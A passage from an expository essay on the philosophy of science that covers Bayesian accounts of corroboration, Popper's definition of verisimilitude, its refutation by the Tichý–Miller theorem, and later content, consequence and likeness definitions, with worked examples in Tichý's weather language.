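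Her own criticism of Bayes factors is harder to answer. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it gives an infinite Bayes factor in favour of the hypothesis that 90 per cent are white, but it hardly tests that hypothesis against other percentages. Bayes factors also stay the same if researchers search through subgroups or keep collecting data until they like the result. Van Dongen and colleagues concede that the severity of a test does not change the evaluation of the data. They recommend calculating beforehand how often an experiment would mislead. With 36 people in each of two groups and a moderate true effect, for example, they find a 9.6 per cent chance of misleading evidence for no effect and a 55.1 per cent chance of an inconclusive result.

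This helps researchers plan a good experiment, but it does not distinguish a planned hypothesis from one that somebody found by searching the same data. A Bayesian can give the hypothesis found by searching a lower initial probability. Mayo answers that the fault lies in the test, not in how believable the hypothesis is. Popper is closer to Mayo on this point because he requires tests to be sincere, although the Bayesian account is closer to his view of content.

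In *Bayesian Philosophy of Science* (2019), Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann return to Sprenger's idea that corroboration depends on the rivals under consideration. A coin that lands heads 530 times in 1,000 tosses shows why the choice of rivals matters. These tosses are about 3,800 times more probable if the coin is fair than if its chance of heads is 0.6, but 2.7 times more probable if the chance is 0.55 than if the coin is fair. The fair-coin hypothesis therefore does very well if 0.6 is its only rival, and slightly badly if investigators also consider 0.55. This dependence on rivals suits Popper's later, comparative view of corroboration, but it also means that a theory can look well corroborated because nobody has thought of a better one.

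*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) counts a test as severe when competing models give its result sharply different probabilities, and so shares the limits of Bayes factors. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) scores a test by dividing its chance of detecting a real effect by its chance of a false alarm. A test that detects 80 per cent of real effects and gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time scores 16. If one in ten of the hypotheses under test is true, about 64 per cent of its positive results are correct. The paper sets a threshold for the score that depends on the hypothesis's initial probability. This makes severity useful for deciding when to trust a result, but it requires initial probabilities, which Popper thought were zero for laws.

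Martin and colleagues avoid initial probabilities. They give each specific hypothesis a degree of possibility, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result that fits it no better than the observed one. This is the p-value of a significance test. The support for a claim is 1 minus the highest possibility of any specific hypothesis that contradicts it. Support starts at zero, so it can rise even for Popper and Miller's "h or not e", whose probability always falls when a Bayesian learns e. This answers Popper and Miller by giving up probability as the measure of support, not by showing that probability can do what they denied. A specific hypothesis that entails the evidence keeps a possibility of 1, so if two rival laws both entail everything observed so far, neither gains support until a test refutes the other or makes it fit less well.

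## Popper's definition of verisimilitude and the proof that it fails

Popper's degree of corroboration, C, gives every refuted theory the same score, −1, and a Bayesian gives every refuted theory a probability of zero, so neither method can rank Newton's theory above Kepler's now that physicists have refuted both. To rank such theories, Popper proposed a definition of verisimilitude, or nearness to the truth, in a lecture, part of which he delivered at Stanford in 1960 and which he published as chapter 10 of *Conjectures and Refutations*. In 1974 three philosophers published proofs that his definition never places one false theory nearer to the truth than another.

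### Why Popper wanted degrees of closeness to the truth

Healy relates in *On Popper on Truth* that Popper avoided the subject of truth in 1934, writing that his logic of science could do without the concepts "true" and "false" and use logical relations between statements instead. Popper accepted the traditional view that a true statement corresponds to the facts, but he saw no hope of explaining what this correspondence is. Ludwig Wittgenstein had compared a statement to a picture that has the same structure as the fact it depicts, and Popper thought this naïve.

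The work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski changed Popper's mind. Tarski used one language to talk about both the statements of another language and the facts they describe. We can then say that the statement "Snow is white" corresponds to the facts if and only if snow is white. Popper conceded that this sounds trivial, but he thought it removed the suspicion that the idea of correspondence was empty or contradictory.

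Truth in this sense does not depend on what anyone believes or can prove. Popper compared it to a mountain peak that is almost always in cloud. A climber who reaches the top may not know it, because he cannot tell the main summit from a lower one nearby. But if an overhanging wall turns him back, he knows he has not reached the top.

Scientists want more than truth. "Twice two is four" is true, but it does not help a physicist with a hard problem. Popper said he would rather have a bold answer to an interesting problem, even one that soon turned out to be false, than a list of true but irrelevant statements. He therefore needed to explain how a false theory could bring scientists closer to their goal.

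Popper had sometimes written that science gets nearer to the truth, but always with a bad conscience, because the phrase seemed vague. Still, he did not want to give it up. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes a 1972 passage in which Popper says that some people, including Einstein, want to call Einstein's theory of gravity probably untrue but a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. Popper considered it a major requirement of scientific method that people should be able to say such things "with a good conscience".

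The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) traces the need for a notion of verisimilitude to three beliefs: that inquiry aims at truth, that it makes progress towards this aim, and that its theories are false or very probably false. Anyone who holds all three must accept that some false theories are nearer to the truth than others. Simple cases make this plausible. The solar system has eight planets, so the claims that it has nine and that it has nine billion are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth.

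Popper listed six kinds of cases where people would say that a new theory corresponds to the facts better than an old one. For example, the new theory may make more precise predictions that pass more precise tests, explain more facts or explain them in more detail, pass tests that the old theory failed, or connect problems that had seemed unrelated. He noticed that the new theory has more content in all six, so he decided to define closeness to the truth by combining truth with content.

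### Truth content and falsity content

So far, content has meant how much a statement rules out. The logical content of a statement is the set of everything that follows from it, and a statement that rules out more has more consequences. If a statement is true, all its consequences are true. If it is false, some are false and others are true. "It always rains on Sundays" is false, but it entails that it rained last Sunday, which may be true. Popper called the set of a theory's true consequences its truth content and the set of its false consequences its falsity content.

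He then defined verisimilitude by comparing these sets. Theory A is nearer to the truth than theory B if and only if

- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A,
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B, and
- A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

The definition works well for true theories, which have no falsity content. Suppose that a die has landed on four. "Four or six" is nearer to the truth than "even", because it is also true and entails everything that "even" does and more. The whole truth, T, is the set of all true statements that a given language can express, and it is nearer to the truth than any other theory. The logical truths are the furthest from the truth of all true theories, because they entail only other logical truths. A false theory is also further from the truth than its own truth content, which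 has the same true consequences and no false ones.

If two false theories each have true consequences that the other lacks, the definition does not rank them. Popper accepted that the definition applied only to theories with comparable contents, and he did not regard this as a serious limitation.

Popper warned against confusing verisimilitude with probability, a mistake he traced back to the ancient Greeks. Xenophanes had described his conjectures as like the truth, and within a few generations writers were using related words to mean likely to happen. Both notions involve approaching truth by degrees, but a statement becomes more probable as it rules out less, and comes closer to the whole truth as it rules out more of what is not the case.

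Popper thought the history of physics contained examples. He inferred from the observed departures from Kepler's ellipses that Newton's theory did not share the known false consequences of Kepler's. He also thought Newton's theory kept Kepler's true consequences, because Kepler's laws follow from it as a first approximation. He concluded that physicists could still prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's after refuting both. But Kepler's laws are not a logical consequence of Newton's theory, which contradicts the statement that planets move in exact ellipses. Popper had therefore not shown that Newton's theory entails every truth that follows from Kepler's laws.

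### The numerical version

Popper also proposed a measure of verisimilitude, on the assumption that truth content and falsity content can be measured. If CtT(h) is the measure of a theory's truth content and CtF(h) that of its falsity content, the simplest version is

Vs(h) = CtT(h) − CtF(h)

In the addenda to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper explained how to calculate both terms from logical probability. Let k be the statement "h or T", which is true if either the theory or the whole truth is. Every true consequence of h follows from both h and T, and so also follows from k. The statement k therefore sums up the theory's truth content, and Popper measured it as he measured any other content:

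CtT(h) = 1 − p(k)

No statement sums up a theory's false consequences in the same way, because any false statement entails true ones as well. Popper instead measured how much the theory adds to its own truth content:

CtF(h) = 1 − p(h|k)

This is zero for a true theory, because k is then equivalent to h. He considered a simpler definition of falsity content, a theory's content minus its truth content. But a contradiction entails everything, and for a die this rule would give it a truth content of 5/6 and a falsity content of only 1/6. The definition he adopted gives it a falsity content of 1.

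To keep the values between −1 and +1, Popper divided the difference by a sum, as he had done in his formula for explanatory power:

Vs(h) = [p(h|k) − p(k)] / [p(h|k) + p(k)]

A logical truth scores 0 and a contradiction scores −1. Suppose someone guesses "six" and a die lands on four. Then k is "four or six", so p(k) is 1/3, and the probability of "six" given k is 1/2. The truth content is 2/3, the falsity content is 1/2, and the verisimilitude is (1/2 − 1/3)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 1/5. If the die had landed on six, the guess would have scored 5/7 and the vaguer true guess "five or six" would have scored 1/2.

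"Five" also scores 1/5 when the die lands on four. That is reasonable if the numbers are only labels, but not if they measure something, because five is then closer to four than six is. For such cases, Popper replaced k with a statement that includes the numbers in between.

| Guess when the die lands on four | Numbers as labels | Numbers as quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Six | 1/5 | −1/5 |
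| Five or six | 1/7 | 1/7 |

In the second column, k for the guess "six" is "four, five or six". This sensibly makes "six" a worse guess than "five", but it departs from the definition. "Four or six" is true, follows from "six", and is stronger than "four, five or six", so it sums up the truth content of "six". Popper got the better ranking by adding a distance between outcomes, which is not part of his notion of content. Several definitions that others later proposed start from such a distance.

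Popper did not expect anyone to calculate the verisimilitude of a theory in physics. He saw no way to give probabilities or contents numerical values other than 0 and 1, except in games of chance and for statistical hypotheses. He therefore relied mainly on comparing sets.

### The Tichý–Miller theorem

In 1974 the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published three consecutive papers, by Pavel Tichý, John Harris and David Miller, that refuted Popper's comparative definition of verisimilitude. Under that definition, one theory can be nearer to the truth than another only if the nearer theory has no false consequences. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, credits this theorem to Tichý, Harris and Miller.

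To prove this, suppose that A is false and nearer to the truth than B. Since A is false, it has at least one false consequence, f. By the third part of the definition, either A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

In the case where A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks, A entails both f and a, so it also entails "f and a". This statement is false because f is false. By the definition, every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B, so B entails "f and a". B therefore entails a, which contradicts the supposition that B lacks it.

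Now suppose B has a false consequence, x, that A lacks. In ordinary logic, the statement "if f then x" is true because f is false. B entails this statement because B entails x. By the definition, A entails every true consequence of B, so A entails "if f then x". But A also entails f, so it entails x, which contradicts the supposition.

Both cases are impossible, so no false theory is nearer to the truth than any other theory, whether true or false. The proof applies to Popper's own example of Newton's and Kepler's theories. Newton's theory has the true consequence that planets depart slightly from their ellipses, and the false consequence that Mercury's orbit rotates more slowly than astronomers observe. The conjunction of the two is false and follows from Newton's theory but not from Kepler's, so Newton's falsity content is not contained in Kepler's. Kepler's laws entail that planets move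 in exact ellipses, and therefore also entail "if Mercury's orbit rotates at Newton's rate, planets move in exact ellipses". This statement is true because Mercury's orbit does not rotate at that rate. Newton's theory does not entail it, so Newton's truth content does not contain all of Kepler's.

*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) compares a diagram showing one false theory as closer to the truth than another, in Popper's sense, to the impossible buildings in M. C. Escher's drawings.

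Popper had already changed the definition slightly in *Objective Knowledge*, by leaving logical truths out of a theory's truth content. Garcia-Duque (2002), in *Four Central Issues in Popper's Theory of Science*, reads this as a response to the problem that logical truths are certain but uninformative. The change does not affect the proof. The true statement a cannot be a logical truth, since B does not entail it, and "if f then x" cannot be one either, since A would then entail x.

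*A Theorem on Versimilitude* (Mortensen 1978) examines which rules of logic the proof needs. The proof's second case uses the rule that x follows from f and "if f then x", where the conditional means "not f, or x". Some systems of relevant logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, reject this rule. Mortensen constructs two theories in such a system. Both contain every true statement of a simple language, but one contradicts itself about two matters and the other about only one of them. The theory with one contradiction has fewer false consequences and the same true ones, so by Popper's definition it is nearer to the truth even though it is false.

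Mortensen argues that scientists sometimes need such a logic, because they keep working with theories they know to be inconsistent. But adopting one saves little of what Popper wanted. Mortensen concedes that the first case of the proof does not depend on the disputed rule, so even in these logics a false theory cannot get closer to the truth by gaining true consequences, as Newton's theory was supposed to have done.

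Harris's result raises a further difficulty for Popper. According to Garcia-Duque, Harris treated corroboration as a special case of verisimilitude, with the experimental data as the standard instead of the whole truth. Garcia-Duque objects that this has an inductive spirit, but the same proof works if we replace "true" with "entailed by the accepted data" and "false" with "contradicted by the accepted data". If the data contradict a theory, they also contradict its conjunction with any other statement, and they entail any conditional whose antecedent is one of its refuted consequences. So if we judge agreement with the data by comparing consequences in Popper's way, a refuted theory never agrees with the data better than another theory does.

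### The weather language

Tichý illustrated the failure with a language that has only three basic statements, which say that it is hot, rainy and windy. Suppose all three are true. Two prisoners in a windowless, air-conditioned cell are guessing the weather. One guesses that it is cold, rainy and windy, making one mistake. The other guesses that it is cold, dry and still, making three. Almost anyone would say that the first prisoner is nearer to the truth.

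The language can describe eight possible states of the weather. Each statement corresponds to the set of states in which it would be true, so there are 2^8, or 256, different statements. A complete description such as "cold, rainy and windy" is true in only one state, and it entails the 128 statements that are true in that state. If the description is false, half of those 128 are also true in the actual state. Every complete false description therefore has 64 true and 64 false consequences, whether it contains one mistake or three.

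The two prisoners' guesses each entail 64 truths, but not the same 64. The first guess entails that it is rainy, and the second does not. The second entails "it is dry or hot", which is true because it is hot, and the first does not. Popper's comparative definition therefore does not rank the guesses, and counting their consequences produces a tie. The tie arises because contrived statements like "it is dry or hot" count as much as "it is rainy" under the definition. Some later definitions are meant to exclude such consequences.

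Every false statement in the language, not only a complete description, has as many true consequences as false ones. Each false consequence c can be paired with the true consequence "c, or it is hot, rainy and windy". Removing the actual state from the true consequence gives c again, so the pairing is one-to-one. A false theory therefore cannot gain true consequences without gaining the same number of false ones. The table also shows Popper's two numerical measures, assuming that all eight states are equally probable.

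| Claim about the weather | Mistakes | True consequences | False consequences | Truth content minus falsity content | Vs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | 128 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hot | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 64 | 64 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 64 | 64 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Dry and still | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Cold | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
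| A logical truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem does not apply to the numerical measures, which do rank false theories. But they too give the prisoners the same score. Tichý showed why. If h is false, h and T exclude each other, so p(k) is simply p(h) + p(T). Popper's formula then becomes

Vs(h) = [p(h) − (p(h) + p(T))²] / [p(h) + (p(h) + p(T))²]

The value of p(T) is fixed for a given language, so the score of a false theory depends only on its own probability. Once we know that two theories are false, we need no further facts about the world to decide which is nearer to the truth.

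Tichý also considered what happens if the second prisoner drops his opinion about the temperature and says only that it is dry and still. He is still wrong about everything he mentions, yet the simple difference now places him nearer to the truth than his cellmate, at 0.29 against 0.25. Garcia-Duque reports the same result for both measures, but Popper's formulas give it only for the simple one. The version with the divisor places him further from the truth than his cellmate, at 0.28 against 0.33.

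Garcia-Duque rejects Tichý's complaint that two equally probable false theories can differ in verisimilitude. He thinks a follower of Popper should expect them to have equal verisimilitude, because greater verisimilitude requires greater content. Popper's own treatment of the die counts against this reply. "Five" and "six" are equally probable, yet Popper scored them at 1/5 and −1/5 when the numbers are quantities. The example of the planets also counts against it, since the claims that there are ten planets and that there are ten billion have roughly equal content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fundamental mistake is to assume that verisimilitude depends only on a theory's content and truth value. On that assumption, the claim that there are eight planets would be equally far from the truth whether there were nine or a thousand.

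The numerical measure does even worse in an infinite universe, where Popper expected p(T) generally to be zero. If a false theory has positive probability, p(k) equals p(h) and p(h|k) is 1. Its falsity content is therefore zero, and it gets the same score as a true theory with the same probability. If the theory is a law with zero probability, p(k) is also zero, and the formula gives it the highest score, 1, as long as p(h|k) is above zero. The measure therefore cannot distinguish false laws from true ones, or from one another, in the kind of universe Popper considered most relevant to science.

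### The retreat to truth content

After the refutation, Popper was tempted to drop falsity content and compare theories by truth content alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this rule, A is nearer to the truth than B if A has all of B's true consequences and at least one more. The theorem does not apply to this rule, because A may have any number of additional false consequences.

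But the rule makes progress far too easy, because it always ranks the logically stronger of two false theories higher. The proof uses the same device as the theorem. Suppose that A and B are false, that A entails all of B's true consequences, and that f is a false consequence of A. For any false consequence x of B, the statement "if f then x" is true and follows from B, so A entails it. Since A also entails f, it entails x. A therefore entails everything that B does, and it is the stronger theory because it also entails something that B does not. Conversely, the stronger of two false theories always has more truth content.

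Anyone who knows that a theory is false can therefore bring it nearer to the truth by adding any claim it does not already entail. The encyclopedia's example starts with the false claim that there are nine planets and adds that they are all made of green cheese. Philosophers call this the child's play objection. In the weather language, "cold" has 8 true consequences, "cold and dry" has 32, and "cold, dry and still" has 64, so the theory gets nearer to the truth each time a false claim is added.

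Miller had made a similar point in his 1974 paper, which Garcia-Duque quotes. Adding a fairy tale to Galileo's theory gives it more consequences, but nobody would call the result a step towards the truth in the way that Newton's theory was. The objection is particularly awkward for Popper because he designed his measure of corroboration to penalise idle additions to a theory, whereas comparison by truth content rewards them.

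### Whether Popper's method needs a definition

Popper did not dispute the refutation. Agassi (1981), his former student and assistant, wrote that Tichý and Miller had refuted the precise theory of verisimilitude to Popper's own satisfaction. He added that Popper still held the theory in general terms and, he thought, still hoped for a better formulation. In *A Note on Verisimilitude* (1976), Popper kept the part of his account that the theorem leaves intact. According to Garcia-Duque, he maintained that one true theory can have more verisimilitude than another because it has more content.

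By 1982 Popper no longer sought a definition of verisimilitude. In an introduction dated that year to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), he says that he accepted the criticism "within minutes of its presentation" and wondered why he had not seen the mistake himself. But he denies that the failure weakens his theory of knowledge. He thinks definitions are rarely useful unless they let a theory explain more from fewer assumptions. He had hoped that this one would strengthen his account of the aims of science, but it had not. He concludes that verisimilitude is not an essential part of his theory and that people can go on using the idea without defining it.

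Popper gives examples from astronomy and biology. The claim that the Earth is at rest while the stars revolve around it is further from the truth than Copernicus's claim that the Earth and other planets circle the Sun. Kepler's theory of elliptical orbits is closer, and Newton's theory is closer still. In biology, Mendel's ideas about heredity seem nearer to the truth than Darwin's, and the discovery of the genetic code was a much larger step toward the truth.

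Popper's position is consistent with what he wrote before the refutation. In *Conjectures and Refutations* he did not expect verisimilitude to change his theory of method, and said its only benefit was to make that theory clearer. The theorem also refutes only his definition, and does not refute the judgement that Kepler came closer to the truth than Copernicus. People judged distances long before anyone defined distance, and when a definition contradicts clear cases like Kepler's, the definition is more doubtful than the cases.

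However, Popper had sought a definition because he thought talk of approaching the truth was vague without one, and abandoning the definition brings the vagueness back. The examples from astronomy seem clear partly because Kepler's ellipses give more accurate positions for the planets than Copernicus's circles do. Popper's definition ignored that kind of closeness, although he had mentioned it in the same chapter. Other examples are less clear. In 1982 he also held that Newton took a step towards the truth in claiming that there is a space at rest whose position no observation can reveal. We cannot compare this claim with its predecessors by measurement, and an undefined notion of closeness to the truth cannot settle disagreements about it.

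Popper's claim that verisimilitude is inessential is also doubtful. In 1962 he thought it mattered most when scientists know that all the available theories are false, which he said often happens in the social sciences. He held that they may still prefer the better of two refuted theories, because they have reason to think it agrees better with the facts. His degree of corroboration cannot express this preference.

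Mortensen suggests that Popper's original definition states a sufficient condition for one theory to be nearer to the truth than another, even if not a necessary one. Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends the definition as a Pareto criterion, which ranks one thing above another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. This describes Popper's definition fairly and explains why it works for true theories. But in ordinary logic no pair of false theories meets the condition, so it can't be used to rank them.

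## Later definitions of verisimilitude

After the Tichý–Miller theorem refuted Popper's definition, most philosophers working on the problem still thought that some false theories are closer to the truth than others, and they looked for a definition that allowed for this. By 2007 they had proposed more than a dozen, according to *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* (Zwart and Franssen 2007). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them into three approaches. The content approach compares the possibilities that theories leave open. The consequence approach keeps Popper's comparison of true and false consequences but ignores contrived consequences. The likeness approach starts from how closely possible states of affairs resemble the actual one.

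The usual test of a definition of verisimilitude is Tichý's weather language, in which the truth is "hot, rainy and windy". A good definition should at least count "cold, rainy and windy" as nearer to the truth than "cold, dry and still".

### Comparing the possibilities that theories allow

A theory allows some possible states and excludes the rest, and the whole truth allows only the actual state. In 1978 David Miller proposed measuring the distance between two theories by their symmetric difference, the set of states that exactly one of them allows. Suppose the weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, and is actually hot, rainy and windy. "Hot and rainy" wrongly allows one state, the hot, rainy and still one, so its distance from the truth is 1. "Cold and dry" wrongly allows two states and wrongly excludes the actual one, so its distance is 3.

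Each prisoner's guess allows one wrong state and excludes the actual one, so both have a distance of 2 and the definition fails the basic test. It also brings back the child's play objection, because adding false claims reduces the distance: "cold" has a distance of 5, "cold and dry" 3, and "cold, dry and still" 2. The true statement "hot" has a distance of 3, so it ranks below "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything. Comparing the sets by inclusion instead of counting does not help, because the stronger of two false theories is then always nearer to the truth, as it is when we compare truth content alone.

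Like Popper's measures, the definition fails because it uses only a theory's truth value and strength. To distinguish "nine planets" from "nine billion planets", we have to add that nine is closer to the true number, eight, than nine billion is.

Theo Kuipers usually takes the truth to be approached as the set of all states that the laws of nature permit, not the one actual state. Suppose that only three kinds of weather are physically possible in some climate: hot, dry and still; hot, rainy and windy; and cold, rainy and windy. One theory permits only "hot, dry and still" and "cold, dry and still". It contains three mistakes, since it permits one impossible state and forbids two possible ones. A second theory also permits "hot, rainy and windy" and so contains only two of those mistakes. It is nearer to the truth even though it is weaker, and neither theory is correct.

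This answers the child's play objection, because a theory that forbids more may forbid something possible. Cevolani, Festa and Kuipers (2013), in *Verisimilitude and belief change for nomic conjunctive theories*, apply the same idea to theories made up of independent statements about what is physically possible or impossible. But the simple version treats all wrongly permitted states as equally bad, even if some closely resemble possible ones. Kuipers later refined it by also comparing how similar states are.

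### Counting only relevant consequences

The consequence approach leaves out contrived consequences, such as the truth "it is dry or hot", which follows from "it is cold, dry and still". The remaining consequences must still be enough to reconstruct the theory, or the definition would ignore part of what the theory claims. Chris Mortensen explored this idea in 1983 but abandoned it as unworkable, and others took it up later.

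The simplest rule counts only basic statements and their negations. In 2011 Gustavo Cevolani, Vincenzo Crupi and Roberto Festa used it to define a theory's score as the number of true basic claims minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of basic statements in the language. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" scores (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3, while "cold, dry and still" scores −1. Adding false claims no longer helps, since "cold" scores −1/3 and "cold and dry" −2/3. However, the true statement "hot or rainy" and the false statement "cold or dry or still" both score 0, the same as a logical truth, because neither entails a basic statement or its negation.

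Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner also count "or" statements as relevant consequences, unless part of the statement could be replaced by anything and the statement would still follow. "Cold and rainy" has the relevant consequences "cold" and "rainy", but not "cold or windy", which would still follow whatever replaced "windy". "Hot or rainy" is a relevant consequence of itself, so its content is kept. If the weather is in fact hot and rainy, then on this definition "hot and dry" is nearer to the truth than "dry", which is nearer than "cold and dry". Popper's definition could not rank these three.

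The original definition never ranks a false theory above a true one, even a logical truth, because a false theory always has at least one false relevant consequence and a logical truth has none. The prisoner who is right about the rain and the wind would therefore be no nearer to the truth than someone who says only that it is either hot or not. Schurz and Weingartner (2010) answer this with a numerical version that adds up weights given to each relevant consequence. This method works only if a theory has a finite number of relevant consequences, which is true in the weather language but not in the languages of physics. Ken Gemes tried in 2007 to extend the approach to richer languages.

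Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, count claims that a theory makes more probable as well as those it entails. "Hot or rainy" is true in six of the eight possible states, and it is hot in four of those six, so the statement raises the probability of "hot" from 1/2 to 2/3. They double the difference, so that a claim the theory entails scores 1 and a claim it contradicts scores −1. "Hot or rainy" therefore scores 1/3 for "hot", 1/3 for "rainy" and 0 for "windy", and its verisimilitude is the average, 0.22. "Cold, rainy and windy" scores −1, 1 and 1, which average 0.33, so this mostly correct statement ranks above the true but vague one.

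### Measuring distances between states

Tichý suggested the likeness approach in the same 1974 paper in which he refuted Popper, and Risto Hilpinen developed it independently. In the weather language, the distance between two states is the number of basic statements on which they differ. The actual state is at distance 0, three states are at distance 1, three at distance 2, and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3. The prisoners' guesses are therefore at distances 1 and 3 from the truth.

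A vaguer statement allows several states, so we need a rule for combining their distances from the truth. Hilpinen compared theories by the closest and the farthest states they allow. One theory is nearer to the truth than another if it does better on one and at least as well on the other. Like Popper's definition, this never ranks a false theory above a true one. For example, "cold, rainy and windy" has a better farthest state than a logical truth but a worse closest state, so the definition does not rank them. In 1977 Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed averaging the two distances. The average is 1 for "cold, rainy and windy" and 1.5 for the logical truth, but it ignores every state in between.

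Tichý and Graham Oddie take the average over all the states that a theory allows:

- "Hot and rainy" allows states at distances 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5.
- "Hot, rainy and still" allows one state at distance 1, so its average is 1.
- "Hot" allows states at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2, so its average is also 1.
- A logical truth allows all eight states, whose distances add up to 12, so its average is 1.5.

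If closeness to the truth is measured by average distance, strengthening a false statement can move it closer to the truth or further away. "Cold" has an average distance of 2. Strengthening it to "cold, rainy and windy" reduces the distance to 1, while strengthening it to "cold, dry and still" increases it to 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but the correct figures are 1 and 2.

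Cevolani and Festa proved that their measure always ranks theories in the same order as the average distance, although the two approaches began with different ideas of verisimilitude. In the weather language, their score is 1 minus two thirds of the average distance. The rankings agree because we count the same mistakes whether we count them in each allowed state and average over the states, or take each basic statement in turn and find the share of allowed states in which it is wrong.

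Niiniluoto now favours the min-sum measure, which combines the distance from the truth of the closest state a theory allows with the sum of the distances of all the states it allows. The smallest distance measures how nearly true the theory is, and the sum penalises theories that leave many states open, especially distant ones. The simplest version averages the two numbers. Niiniluoto's own version rescales both and gives them adjustable weights. The last column of the table divides the smallest distance by 3 and the sum by 12, their largest possible values, and weights them equally. In every column, lower numbers mean that a theory is nearer to the truth.

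| Statement | True? | Symmetric difference | Average distance | Simple min-sum | Rescaled min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Hot | Yes | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| Hot and dry | No | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| A logical truth | Yes | 7 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
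| Cold | No | 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Cold and dry | No | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.63 |

The measures rank the true statement "hot" and the false statement "hot, rainy and still" differently. Average distance puts them equally close to the truth, the simple min-sum measure puts the false statement closer, and the rescaled min-sum measure puts the true statement closer.

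The child's play objection also applies to the simple version, which places "cold, dry and still" (3) nearer to the truth than "cold" (4.5). Rescaling reverses that order only if the sum has less than 1.6 times the weight of the closest distance. Niiniluoto's measure can therefore avoid the objection only with certain weights, and nothing in the weather language dictates that choice.

Schurz and Weingartner think the main defect of the likeness approach is that, even if everyone agrees on the distances between states, there are many ways to extend them to vaguer theories. They call the choice "intuitively underdetermined".

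### Whether a stronger truth is always nearer the whole truth

Popper held that if one true theory entails another but is not entailed by it, the stronger theory is nearer to the truth. Miller, Kuipers, Niiniluoto, and Schurz and Weingartner all accept this principle. Tichý and Oddie reject it. Cevolani and Festa also reject it, although their measure grew out of Popper's idea.

Averaging violates the principle even in the weather language. "Hot or dry or windy" is true and excludes only one state, "cold, rainy and still", which contains two mistakes. The remaining seven states have an average distance of 10/7, or 1.43. The stronger truth "hot or dry" also excludes "cold, rainy and windy", which contains only one mistake. This raises the average to 9/6, or 1.5, the same as for a logical truth, so the stronger truth is farther from the whole truth than the weaker one. "Hot, rainy and windy,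 or else cold and dry" has an average of 1.67, which is worse than a logical truth's. Schurz and Weingartner's numerical measure follows Popper and gives "hot or dry" a score of 1/6 and "hot or dry or windy" a score of 1/9, where a higher score is better.

The best argument for the principle is that moving from a true theory to a stronger true one rules out only false possibilities. Anyone who does so keeps every truth they had, gains at least one and takes on no falsehood. The average distance from the truth can still rise, because it is the number of mistakes a person should expect to make when picking one of the allowed states at random. Someone guessing the complete weather from "hot or dry" will on average do slightly worse than someone guessing it from "hot or dry or windy".

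The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the principle with an example based on the number of planets, which is eight. The example uses three series of claims, each of which gets stronger from top to bottom.

| False claims | True claims | Other false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 8, or 10 to 20 | 9, or 10 to 20 |
| 11 to 20 | 8, or 11 to 20 | 9, or 11 to 20 |
| … | … | … |
| 19 or 20 | 8, or 19 or 20 | 9, or 19 or 20 |
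| 20 | 8 or 20 | 9 or 20 |

The claims in the left-hand and right-hand columns seem to get farther from the truth as they get stronger, since they exclude the better guesses first. The true claims in the middle differ only slightly from those on either side, so it would be odd if they got steadily closer to the truth while their neighbours got farther from it. If they too get farther from the truth, Popper's principle is false.

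The argument is persuasive for the upper rows but weaker for the lower ones, where averaging does not support it. If distance is the difference from eight, the average for the middle column rises from 6.4 in the top row to 8.4 for "8, or 17 to 20", then falls to 6 for "8 or 20", which is lower than in the top row. The average for the right-hand column also rises and then falls, starting and ending at 6.5. "9 or 20" is not obviously farther from the truth than "9, or 10 to 20", because one of its two possibilities is nearly right. A defender of Popper's principle can also reply that including the true number is not a slight difference, since only the claims in the middle column are compatible with the truth.

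The dispute is partly about method. Tichý tested definitions against ordinary judgements about particular cases, while Popper and Miller distrusted such judgements and started from general principles that fit the rest of their theory of science. Niiniluoto recommends adjusting principles and judgements to one another until they agree. Popper's principle is hard to give up if the aim is a theory that is as informative as possible while remaining true, but it is hard to justify if the aim is to measure how far the possibilities a theory allows are, on the whole, from the truth.

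### Whether content and likeness can be combined

Zwart and Franssen asked whether a single ranking of theories could adequately reflect both content and likeness. They used a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, which shows that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options meets certain fairness conditions. In their version, two voters rank theories, one by content and the other by likeness.

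The content ranking places theory A at least as high as theory B if B allows every state that A allows, except possibly the actual one. The likeness ranking does so if A is at least as good as B in both its best and its worst states. Zwart and Franssen looked for a rule that takes only these two rankings and produces a combined one, subject to three requirements:

- Unanimity: if both rankings place A above B, so does the combined one.
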